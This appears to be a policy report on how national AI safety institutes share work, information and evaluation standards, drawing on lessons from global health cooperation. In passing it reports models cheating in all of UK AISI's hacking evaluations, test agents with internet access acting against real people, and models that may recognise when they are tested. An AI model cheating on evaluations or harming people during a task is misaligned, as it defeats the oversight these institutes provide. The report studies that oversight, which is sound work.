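The British plan, from DSIT (2025), was meant to maintain the institute's current operations. The extra £120 million, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), is half the amount planned for those four years. The Canadian figure is from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The European and Singaporean figures are from Araujo and colleagues, who could not determine what Japan or France was spending.

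UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart had about a dozen employees in 2024. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish the American body in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Canada's budget averages C$10 million a year, much of which goes through existing research bodies. It makes sense for an institute with a budget that size to pick a few subjects.

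### How the division came about

Governments set up the institutes one at a time, without dividing the risks among them, and mostly built on what they already had. Singapore gave new duties to an existing research centre, and Canada drew on its National Research Council and its three national AI institutes. France put more emphasis on innovation than the first institutes did.

The Network has since planned some joint work. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, members settled the Network's priorities, governance and collaborations at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led the multilingual tests, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. In 2026, Singapore, Canada and France each took on writing about one open question of good practice.

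These arrangements divide the work on particular projects. No institute is known to have stopped working on a risk because another one covers it, which would be better evidence of the self-organizing division of labour that Gehring and Faude describe. So far, the institutes' fields have mostly grown out of national circumstances, and members have planned together only tasks they can finish in a few months.

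### What is hard to share

Some of what institutes know belongs to the developers. A company may show testers its model's weights, its training data or the details of its algorithms, any of which a competitor would want. If an institute shared this information too freely, the company could stop volunteering it.

Other knowledge is classified. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may need state secrets to write the questions and mark the answers. A partner without the necessary security clearance might be told the conclusion but couldn't judge whether the marking was sound.

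The Canadian institute would allow evaluators to share dangerous test sets, such as those on biological weapons, only with carefully vetted recipients who need them. Everyone else would get an account of how the evaluators built and checked the set, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

Even harmless test sets lose their value if later models train on them, so the Canadian institute wants evaluators to withhold part of each one. Releasing just half of a set could be too much, because a developer can use the released questions to generate many similar ones for training. Keeping the questions secret protects the test but makes it harder for an institute's partners to check the test.

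### A proposal for what Britain and the United States should share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the two leading institutes should share with the Network. Sharing would help other institutes contribute sooner and could spare companies conflicting requests from different countries. It would also make leaks more likely, and criminals could use the methods testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

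Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share information by default unless it seems likely to be commercially sensitive, or a leak could speed up the development of more capable AI or endanger national security. If the danger is unclear, they should decide case by case. If it is clear, they should keep the information out of the Network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

| Default | Information |
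|---|---|
| Share | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, results of any test once the model is out |
| Keep out of the Network | Results from before release while the model is still unreleased, access to unreleased models, companies' proprietary information, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

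The first row describes much of what the members already share. But to divide pre-deployment evaluation, institutes would need the first two items in the last row. Under Thurnherr's scheme, members could share the work of designing tests, but only small groups of allies could rely on each other's results before a release.

Her caution made sense for institutes that depend on companies' goodwill. She expects the advice to need frequent revision, and thinks keeping companies cooperative may matter less if the two institutes gain the power to demand information. As a middle course, developers might agree in advance which partner institutes can see which results. An institute could then share a finding without negotiating in the last weeks before a launch.

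### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian institute, by contrast, says evaluators should disclose as much as possible and have a reason for whatever they hold back. At a minimum, they should report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

How much more the institutes disclose depends on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls, and developers might need all the details of a weakness to fix it.

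The Canadian institute differs most from Thurnherr's scheme on jailbreaks. It thinks evaluators could securely send the methods to bodies with an established role in making models safer, such as the Network's members. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to give the Network detailed methods. The Canadian position would support specialization better, because a partner who has the method can repeat the test. But it relies on all ten members being able to keep a secret equally well, and a single leak could expose everyone who uses the model.

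Neither scheme binds anyone. The United States has moved towards disclosing less. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced a letter to two White House officials in June, in which Budd (2026) cited the centre's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, so other institutes were not getting even the kind of finding it used to make public.

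### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Governments are more likely to share their most sensitive material bilaterally, with partners they already trust. Canada and Australia have a memorandum on AI safety, and the American institute and the EU's AI Office began a technical dialogue in 2024. Britain and Canada announced a partnership in May 2024, and in July 2025 their institutes signed a C$1 million agreement to fund alignment research.

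Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after news that Britain would regain its access to American models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, on new risks and on test methods. The two governments will also work on compatible standards. For sensitive reporting they will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels", those of the intelligence alliance between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

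Those channels already have the secure systems and cleared staff that the Network lacks. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU do not, so the members that know most about testing in languages other than English could miss the most serious warnings.

The agreement is also vaguer about joint testing than about exchanging information. Britain and Canada are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement includes no promise to share unreleased models or to accept each other's results. Building a whole network from two-country agreements would not be easy either, since ten members make 45 pairs, each needing its own agreement.

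### Where specialization fails

Dividing the work can leave some risks untested. In the earlier example, the first institute tests hacking in English and the second tests everyday harms in many languages. Even if both did their jobs perfectly, neither would notice that the model helps with hacking when someone asks in Telugu.

Some subjects also get too little attention. Cavanaugh and Camilleri single out methods for identifying AI agents and tracing their actions, and industry figures have called for Britain to invest in AI verification. Araujo and colleagues record an older criticism that the institutes' focus on safety could lead them to neglect fairness and bias. Canada has since addressed this in part by funding research on how models treat speakers of different dialects.

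When institutes specialize, their work can also become impossible for others to check. If each institute in the example repeated a quarter of its partner's tests, the total would rise from 84 weeks to 132, still less than half the time separate testing would take. But this estimate assumes that the second institute keeps enough hackers to do a cyber test in ten weeks. If it lets them go, it may no longer be able to run a cyber test, or even to tell whether its partner's report is any good. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which nobody tries a different approach.

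Institutes could limit this danger by specializing fully only where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. For example, a second speaker of the language can quickly check whether a translated prompt makes sense. But for tests of whether a model could help with a biological weapon, at least two institutes should probably keep the skills and access to do the work, even if one of them is slower.

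The other weakness is dependence on a single institute. If every member had left frontier cyber testing to UK AISI, the 17-day interruption of its access would have affected them all. The second institute in the example could hardly have taken over the testing, since twelve cyber tests would take it 120 weeks, more than three times its normal workload.

The American centre would have been a poor substitute for UK AISI, and not just because of its size. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that about six months earlier the commerce secretary had asked two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre. Budd had asked the same two officials to let it publish again. Cairncross heads the office that made the September request to keep new models from UK AISI. If the report is right, he had influence over both the American centre's work and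 UK AISI's access to new models, so a country relying on either body was partly relying on him.

An institute can also leave its partners without evaluations they rely on by changing its plans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to put more effort into research and into supporting British testing companies, which could mean fewer pre-release evaluations. That might be sensible for Britain, but its partners would have no vote on it and could need years to build their own evaluation teams.

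## Agreeing on common test methods and standards

An institute can rely on a partner's results more easily if both use the same methods. A world body could order all its testers to use them, but separate institutes have to find another way to agree, and so far they have done so mainly for the simplest kind of test.

### A game in which both sides want to agree

Suppose two institutes have each written a standard for the same test. Both would gain from using the same standard, but whichever one switches has to rewrite its software and retrain its staff. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the first institute's gain, then the second's.

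| | Second institute uses the first's standard | Second institute uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| First institute uses its own standard | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First institute uses the second's standard | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. If both institutes use the first one's standard, the second may wish both used its own, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. An agreement therefore lasts without enforcement, unlike an agreement to limit fishing, which each country can profit from breaking.

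Choosing the standard is harder, because each institute is tempted to hold out and hope the other gives way. If q is the chance that the second institute gives way, the first expects 3q from holding out and 2(1 − q) from giving way itself. These are equal when q is 0.4. If neither can predict the other, the balanced outcome is for each to hold out 60% of the time, and the chance that they end up with the same standard is

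0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

Each institute then gets an average payoff of 1.2, compared with 2 if it had given way at the start and an average of 2.5 if the institutes had tossed a coin. A central authority could decide which standard to use, but anything that makes one standard the obvious choice could also lead the institutes to agree.

The payoffs are probably different when governments decide how much risk to accept. A government that thinks another's limit is reckless may prefer to keep its own. If each government gets 2.5 instead of 0 when both keep their own limits, neither has a reason to accept the other's for a payoff of 2. A world body could still impose one limit, but at least one government would be worse off and might refuse to comply.

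### How a method spreads without an authority

Institutes can come to share test methods by using the same software, without a formal agreement. Teams that build their tests in Inspect query models, handle errors and store logs in much the same way. UK AISI made Inspect public in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. In June 2026 it released more of its software with an Engineering Playbook, a plan organizations can use for "building their own AISI". Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools, and that Britain often helped foreign governments set up similar bodies. Singapore has its own toolkit, Moonshot, which also includes many public tests.

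A respected first draft has a similar effect. Writing guidance from scratch is slow, so people who already have a decent text tend to edit it, and whoever writes first has a good chance of the larger benefit. Developers have also written down their own methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, describes how developers test for dangerous capabilities and calls itself a snapshot of current practice.

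Staff exchanges help with things that written guidance leaves out, such as which odd-looking logs are worth reading. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to allow transfers of experts, share access to models and test them jointly. It is hard to tell how much difference the transfers have made.

Buyers can push testers towards a common method too, since a bank choosing between two models will want reports it can compare. Publicity and promises to governments have had some effect on developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twenty companies that had promised to publish a safety policy, sixteen of them at the Seoul summit in 2024. Twelve had published one by December 2025. Every policy in METR's first comparison, from August 2024, used capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological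 weapon.

Finally, a law in a large market can spread a test method well beyond it, because a company may find it cheaper to test every model the way its strictest major market requires. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that how the state applies this law will affect AI governance around the world. The European Union's rules deal more directly with how to run an evaluation.

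### From an American draft to a common document

Members of the Network discussed good practice at the meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025. On 30 January 2026, before the Network had published its conclusions, the US agency NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software marks a model's answers to a set of questions or tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March.

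The Network's list came out two weeks after the draft. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight points of agreement. Evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and decide whether to measure a model's best or usual performance. They should check the quality of their work, report each evaluation separately and put the main findings in plain language. They should also work to make results valid outside the test, including by stating the uncertainty in those results, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

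The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed. By July, individual institutes had written papers on three of them.

| Open question in February 2026 | What followed by July |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models, meaning theories of how an ability could lead to real harm? | No paper among those the members announced |
| What should evaluators test first when resources are short? | A French paper, though the Network's guidance still describes parts of the question as open |
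| What information should evaluators share? | A Canadian paper |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No paper among those the members announced |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems and not just models? | A Singaporean paper |

The day after the list appeared, NIST wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its recent draft, NIST AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July. It cites NIST AI 800-2 about ten times, and its two main parts correspond to the first two of the draft's three parts.

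The British also got some of what they wanted. The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls performance optimization, and its recommended procedure for elicitation comes from UK AISI. It lists both Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software. Real guidance has many parts that members can divide among themselves, unlike the coordination game, in which one institute's standard has to win outright. The Americans supplied most of the outline and the British the details on elicitation, which they had worked on for years.

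### What the July guidance asks of evaluators

The Network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, including private testing companies that may be running their first tests. None of it is binding, even on the Network's members.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing the model and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that the test measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard for the models they are comparing. They should also find out whether the questions could have been in the training data.

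To make results comparable, the Network separates marking a model's answers from getting the model to produce them. Evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way, but they can vary the prompts and settings. To compare models on one particular prompt, they should keep that prompt fixed. To find the most each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less able than it is. This approach would have helped with the reading test in the 2024 pilot, where the institutes prompted the model in different ways.

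The most detailed advice concerns capability elicitation. Evaluators should divide the test questions into three separate groups:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out and reading the model's answers by hand.
- A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the questions, for improving the prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is complete and which alone provides the reported score.

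Without this separation, evaluators could adjust a prompt until it happened to suit the questions that produce the final score, making the model seem more capable than it is. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. However, the separation leaves fewer questions for the final score, which makes it less precise. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for exploring, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model got half of those 46 right, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The Network describes these proportions as a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a very large set of questions can reserve a larger share for the final score.

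Keeping records lets others check all this. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the logs of any language model that marked the outputs. They should record the model's version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting, including whether the safeguards were on. The company matters because some providers compress a model to save money, which can make it perform worse. Evaluators should also note which settings they tried and rejected, and label each run as a trial or a final test.

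### What the guidance leaves out

The July guidance covers existing automated tests, most of which measure capability. It does not explain how to build a new test. The Network also left out most of the methods that institutes use to study the more serious dangers.

| Subject left out | Why agreement may be harder | Common guidance by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard testing | A detailed method for testing safeguards can also help people defeat them | None from the Network |
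| Agentic evaluations | Tools, test environments and time limits all affect the score | The Network plans to work on them next |
| Propensity evaluations | The behaviour may be rare, and models may recognize a test | None from the Network |
| Human uplift studies | They need human participants, time and money | None from the Network, but an American draft is open for comment |
| Interpretation of results | It soon leads to the question of how much risk is acceptable | None from the Network |

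The Network also left out expert assessments of a model's professional skills and the newer "open-world" evaluations. The July guidance contains no practical advice on the points about languages and cultures that the Network made in February.

Starting small has innocent explanations. The Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and says it may address the other subjects later. Some of those subjects are also scientifically difficult. The two institutes that separately built the same agentic tests got quite different scores for one model, so declaring one way of building them correct would have been premature.

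The lack of guidance on interpreting results is different, because it can't be put down to a lack of existing text. The third part of the NIST draft covers analysing and reporting results, and the Network could have copied most of that draft's structure. The Network's own guidance recommends stating the uncertainty of a score but doesn't address what the score means for the people who have to act on it. The closely related February question about risk models didn't get a paper either. Agreement seems easiest where a wrong answer does little harm, software can do the marking and no government has to change its view of what is dangerous.

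In about five months, the members went from a short list of principles to fairly exact instructions without any open disagreement over basic methods, but they published no common thresholds. This is good evidence for the prediction that institutes will agree on how to run tests long before governments agree on acceptable risk.

UK AISI announced the Network's guidance on 23 July. Two days later, agents with internet access in the institute's own hacking tests began acting against real people, which made the guidance's omission of agentic tests look important. The Network does recommend switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it, to stop models from cheating by finding answers online. But the institute had given its agents access on purpose, so following that advice exactly might not have prevented the incident.

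Uplift studies may be the next subject on which the United States drafts guidance first. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) If the Network later publishes guidance on uplift that follows this draft, it will be the second time that the first body to write a draft has set the terms.

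### Europe's rules and the formal standards bodies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, has more legal weight behind it. It gives developers a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. According to the Network, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must come from the model rather than a fault in the test, it must hold outside the test, and another team must be able to reproduce it.

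These requirements overlap a good deal with the Network's February points, so developers don't yet face conflicting ideas of a good evaluation. But the Code is stricter in at least one respect, because it calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice. A developer that only followed the Network's guidance might therefore still fall short in Europe.

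Formal standards come from older organizations with members far beyond the Network. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, the most important for AI. In August 2024 it had 39 participating countries, 31 published AI standards and 35 more in development. The European body CEN-CENELEC writes standards to support the AI Act, and the American-dominated IEEE also writes AI standards. The UN's International Telecommunication Union has tried to take a larger role, but critics complain of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have left.

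ISO and its partner have wide membership and long experience, but they are slow. They usually revise a standard every five years, while the leading AI models change every few months. They also sell most of their standards, which some potential users cannot afford. Each country has one seat at ISO, normally held by its national standards body, so an AI institute can take part only as an adviser or by having one of its experts nominated to a working group.

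Fort proposed three ways for the institutes to become more involved, and thinks governments could use all of them at once.

| Who would write the standards | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governments that signed the Seoul declaration | High | Low | High | Testing methods and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
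| SC 42, with advice from the institutes | Low | High | Low | Common vocabulary and standards that let systems work together |

The Network has since become something like Fort's first group, though its guidance is less formal than a standard. She was right that a small group of friendly governments could work quickly on measurement. She also hoped the group could agree on safety thresholds, but it has not. The Network's legitimacy is still weak because China had no part in writing the guidance. China and the United States are both active in ISO's work, so a method that began in the Network could reach Chinese testers through SC 42, if it was still useful by the time ISO adopted it.

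### Britain's plan for developers

In October 2026, UK AISI began to apply the same approach to how companies build models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers and others on better practices, which could later become the basis for formal standards. It does not want to make these practices compulsory. The paper also names the American centre as another technical authority.

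Persuading companies to adopt safety practices is harder than persuading testers to adopt a common method. Two institutes that use the same log format both benefit, and neither gains by dropping it. But a developer that adds weeks of security work may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so each company would prefer the others to go first. The companies' situation is closer to the fishing agreement than to the coordination game. Voluntary guidance may still work for practices that are cheap or that companies already want, but the expensive ones will probably need a law or strong pressure from customers.

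### The dangers of agreeing

Ten members can most easily agree on what they all already do. One of the eight February points is that evaluations "should be done for a reason", which nobody is likely to dispute. An evaluator could follow all eight and still miss a dangerous ability, and a government might then treat that compliance as proof of good work.

Still, basic advice is useful when basic mistakes are common, and even specialists made one in the maths test of the 2024 pilot. The July guidance is also much more specific than the February list, so the first agreement didn't stop members from reaching a more demanding one. Institutes can do more than the guidance recommends. The main risk is that buyers and regulators will treat meeting the minimum as a guarantee.

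Agreeing on a common standard too early could also commit institutes to a weak method, because testing methods are still changing. In AI 800-3, NIST applied a newer family of statistical models to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It has also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both the scores and how fast the frontier seems to advance. If the institutes had agreed on a low limit in 2024, they might now be underestimating how capable models are and how quickly they are improving.

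Voluntary guidance is easier to correct than a formal standard. NIST's drafts are open to public comment, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered the agency new findings on how reliably AI agents behave. But a method can become hard to change even if no rule requires it. Once institutes have years of scores from the same test, switching to a better one means new scores can't be compared with old ones, so the institutes can no longer tell how much models have improved. They could avoid this by running both versions on several models before dropping the old one, though that takes time and computing power.

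The third danger is that institutes with the same methods will have the same blind spots. If a common method raised the correlation between two institutes' misses from 0.25 to 0.5, and each still missed a serious flaw 30% of the time, the chance that at least one caught it would fall from about 86% to 80.5%.

However, a good common method should also make each institute better at its job. If it cut each one's chance of missing the flaw from 30% to 20%, the chance that both miss it would be

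0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

At least one institute would then catch the flaw 88% of the time, slightly more often than before they agreed on common methods. In this example, agreement improves detection as long as each institute's miss rate falls below about 23%. That seems plausible for an inexperienced institute that learns to read its logs, but less so for one that was already careful.

Institutes can get much of the benefit of common standards without making their tests alike. They can agree on how to mark answers, state uncertainty and keep records, while writing their own tasks and choosing how to draw out a model's abilities. Hidden questions are another safeguard. Alexandra Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (July 2026) describes an American programme that grades models on data reserved for that purpose. The programme will start with models that handle both images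 and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A single hidden test could have blind spots, so it would be safer for several institutes to keep separate ones.

The Network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference, in case the provider is serving a faulty copy of the model. This check is sensible, but it could make shared errors more likely. A team that looks for mistakes only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer, even when both have failed to draw out a dangerous ability. Evaluators could guard against this by reading as many logs when the scores match as when they differ.

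## Lessons from global health

Governments have cooperated on health for much longer than on AI, and they have tried both separate bodies and a central one. The World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency founded in 1948, has the formal job of directing and coordinating international health work. It works alongside large funds it doesn't control, and alongside national regulators and laboratories that answer to their own governments.

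### Separate funds for the same clinics

Around 2000, donors wanted visible results against particular diseases and tight control over spending. They set up Gavi in 2000 to pay for vaccines in poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002. By 2019 the two handled 14% of development aid for health, according to *Reimagining the Future of Global Health Initiatives* (Witter, Palmer and colleagues, 2023). Many smaller initiatives followed. *Global health initiatives in Africa* (2016) puts the number of initiatives created over 20 years at more than 100.

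The organizations began with different jobs, but their work came to overlap. *The Health Systems Funding Platform* recounts that Gavi's board narrowly decided in December 2005 to fund health systems in general as well as vaccination, and that the Global Fund later did the same. Witter and colleagues heard that competition for donors' money encouraged this kind of expansion. They also found that UN agencies had partly become suppliers and subcontractors for the funds. AI institutes that divide up the risks today could also end up doing overlapping work if, say, cybersecurity attracts the biggest budgets.

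The funds helped reduce deaths and illness from HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood infections, partly by lowering the prices of medicines and vaccines. Their share of the improvement is less certain. Critics told Witter and colleagues that some funds claim credit for every life saved by a programme that governments and other donors also paid for. An AI institute defending its budget could make the same mistake by counting every flaw it reports as one that nobody else would have found.

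Health ministries carried much of the burden of having several funders. In Senegal, each fund had its own procedures, contacts and coordinating body, and one person there complained that "the focus is much more on satisfying Geneva than the communities". District managers in Ghana had to answer for results in their areas while donors ran projects that bypassed them. Earlier research reviewed in *Global health initiative investments and health systems strengthening* (2013) found that the Global Fund's monitoring tools had reportedly undermined national programmes in Cambodia, Cameroon and Uganda. The Fund also required countries to set up new committees, which gave campaign groups more of a voice but often duplicated existing ones, according to *National and subnational HIV/AIDS coordination* (2010).

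Most people interviewed in Ghana and Sierra Leone for *Synergies and fragmentation in country level policy and program agenda setting* (2021) found the overlap disruptive, but a few argued that separate programmes are sometimes necessary to get results quickly. Most of the evidence about the burden comes from interviews like these, which show that officials were frustrated but not how many hours or lives were lost to duplication. No one can know how much money a single fund would have raised, either.

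A developer dealing with several AI institutes is in a similar position to a health ministry dealing with several funds, except that the ministry needs the money and has to fill in the forms, while the developer can usually refuse. A second test can also find something new, while a second report to another funder mostly repeats the same facts in a different format. Experience in global health is therefore a reason for institutes to share access requests, security checks and log formats, but a much weaker reason to stop testing the same model twice.

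### What the Lusaka Agenda changed

Donors and recipient countries have tried many times to make the funds work together. The best-known recent attempt began in 2022 and produced the Lusaka Agenda in December 2023. The agenda called for five long-term changes, including more support for basic health care and better coordination between the funds.

The reformers started with bold aims and scaled them back as time ran out and some donors lost interest. *Evaluation of the Future of Global Health Initiatives (FGHI) process* (Bigmore, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a declaration of intent without binding commitments, and reports that a year later agreement on the changes was only superficial. The Center for Global Development's *Gavi and the Global Fund Replenishments* calls change "slow and marginal" and criticizes both funds' boards for not adopting a concrete plan or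 measurable targets. The Center had proposed 33 indicators and milestones for tracking progress.

In July 2026, members of the Global Fund's board were still asking for a joint plan with Gavi that had deadlines and indicators, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). Gavi has moved faster on its own procedures. It says it has replaced several funding streams, each with its own application, with a single budget for each country. This suggests that an organization can simplify its own paperwork without reaching much agreement with others.

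The slow progress fits poorly with Gehring and Faude's theory that institutions with the same members will sort out their overlaps. Gavi and the Global Fund share many donors, who have the power to insist on reform. Witter, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives*, explain that donors haven't used that power together, partly because the existing funds suit them. Some of the people the researchers consulted thought the boards were designed to prevent change. Spicer, Agyepong and colleagues (2020), in *‘It’s far too complicated’*, also found that fragmentation had persisted despite many efforts at coordination.

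AI institutes don't even have donors in common, but they are young and mostly small. Witter and colleagues found it easier to create a new health body than to reform an old one, because an existing body's staff, grant recipients and political supporters stand to lose from reform. If institutes want a common format for test records, they should probably agree on it before each has years of results in its own format.

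### How medicines regulators learned to rely on each other

Medicines regulators have done much better without giving up their separate authority, which they had good reason to keep. Around 1960, West Germany and Britain allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. In the United States, a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more data, and the drug never reached the market. If a single world regulator had approved thalidomide as West Germany did, the approval would have applied in every country.

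But separate regulators also asked for different evidence, so a company might have to repeat animal studies or rewrite its whole application for each market. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to deal with this. Its expert groups draft a technical guideline, the regulators put it out for public comment, and each regulator brings the final version into its own rules. In 2000 ICH agreed on a common format for applications, so that a company could organize the same evidence once for all three markets.

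The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for much of the evidence that drug regulators review, but each agency makes its own decision. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, while the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it on the basis of the same main trials. After thirty years of common guidelines, the two agencies still disagreed about how much benefit justifies how much risk. AI institutes should expect similar disagreements, which needn't mean that their common methods have failed.

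Factory inspections were harder, because a regulator that relies on another country's inspectors doesn't see the factory itself. The European Union and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but its provisions on medicine factories never came fully into operation. A 2012 American law gave the FDA clearer authority to accept foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed European authorities auditing one another's inspectorates, while the Europeans assessed the FDA. A revised agreement took effect for eight EU countries in November 2017 and covered all 28 by July 2019. Each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself when it saw a special need.

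Regulators can also share the review of a medicine. In Project Orbis, which the FDA began in 2019, several agencies examine a cancer drug at the same time and discuss it, but each makes its own decision.

WHO's prequalification programme helps countries that can't do a full review of a medicine themselves. WHO recruits assessors, many of them from national regulators, to examine the manufacturer's data, and sends inspectors to its factories. The Global Fund generally lets countries spend its grants only on medicines that have passed this review or that a strict national regulator has approved, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to apply. With the manufacturer's consent, a national regulator can get WHO's confidential reports and aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve the medicine.

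| Arrangement | Began | Later milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICH guidelines | 1990 | Common application format, 2000 | 10 years |
| EU-US recognition of factory inspections | 1998 | All EU members covered, 2019 | 21 years |
| WHO prequalification of medicines | 2001 | National regulators start using its full reports to speed up approval, about 2012 | About 11 years |
| Project Orbis | May 2019 | First joint review completed, September 2019 | 4 months |

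Project Orbis could move quickly because the agencies already had a common application format, confidentiality agreements and years of contact between their staff. Finding out whether another agency's people were competent was slower. The FDA and European regulators did this by studying how each other's inspectors worked. An agency learns more this way than by reading finished reports. Each European factory that American inspectors could skip under their agreement also left them more time for factories elsewhere.

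AI institutes could observe each other's work fairly cheaply, as medicines regulators did. A Japanese tester could sit with the British team through a whole evaluation, read the same logs and report back on whether the Japanese institute should accept British results of that kind. The institutes might need much less time than the regulators' 21 years, because they are few and several already use the same software. But medicines regulators could check inspectors against a detailed standard for what makes a good factory, and the institutes have nothing comparable for agentic tests. Most institutes also can't demand data as medicines regulators can, so an institute could ask its partner for a full report and find that the developer had shown the partner very little.

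### Flu viruses and Indonesia's refusal

Flu surveillance combines national laboratories with a shared international assessment. WHO started its flu network in 1952, and well over a hundred countries now have a national centre in it. Each centre collects samples from patients, identifies the viruses and sends a selection, including any unusual ones, to one of a few larger laboratories for closer study. Twice a year, WHO brings experts together to compare the results and recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain.

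The system works well partly because the laboratories study different samples. A centre in Peru has Peruvian samples, so its work adds something even if its methods are identical to everyone else's. The same is true of AI institutes that test in different languages, but not of five institutes that run the same hacking test on the same model. Flu surveillance is also unusually well organized. For public health surveillance as a whole, *Rethinking the World Health Organization's leadership of global health governance* (2024) finds fragmented data and poorly aligned priorities, which make it harder for WHO to take decisions.

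A laboratory can contribute only if its government allows it to send samples. Early in 2007, Indonesia, which had the most human deaths from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sharing samples of the virus. It had learned that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. Its health minister argued that poor countries were giving away viruses but would be unable to afford the vaccines, or would find that rich countries had already bought them all.

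WHO couldn't order Indonesia to resume sharing flu viruses. Governments negotiated for four years and in 2011 adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which links virus sharing to vaccine access. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A manufacturer that wants them signs a binding contract with WHO and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces. Manufacturers that use WHO's flu laboratory network also together pay half its estimated running costs each year.

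Nobody can say how much the refusal harmed surveillance. H5N1 didn't begin to spread easily between people in those years, and the 2009 pandemic came from a different flu virus. If a dangerous change had appeared in Indonesia in 2008, the rest of the world might have learned of it late.

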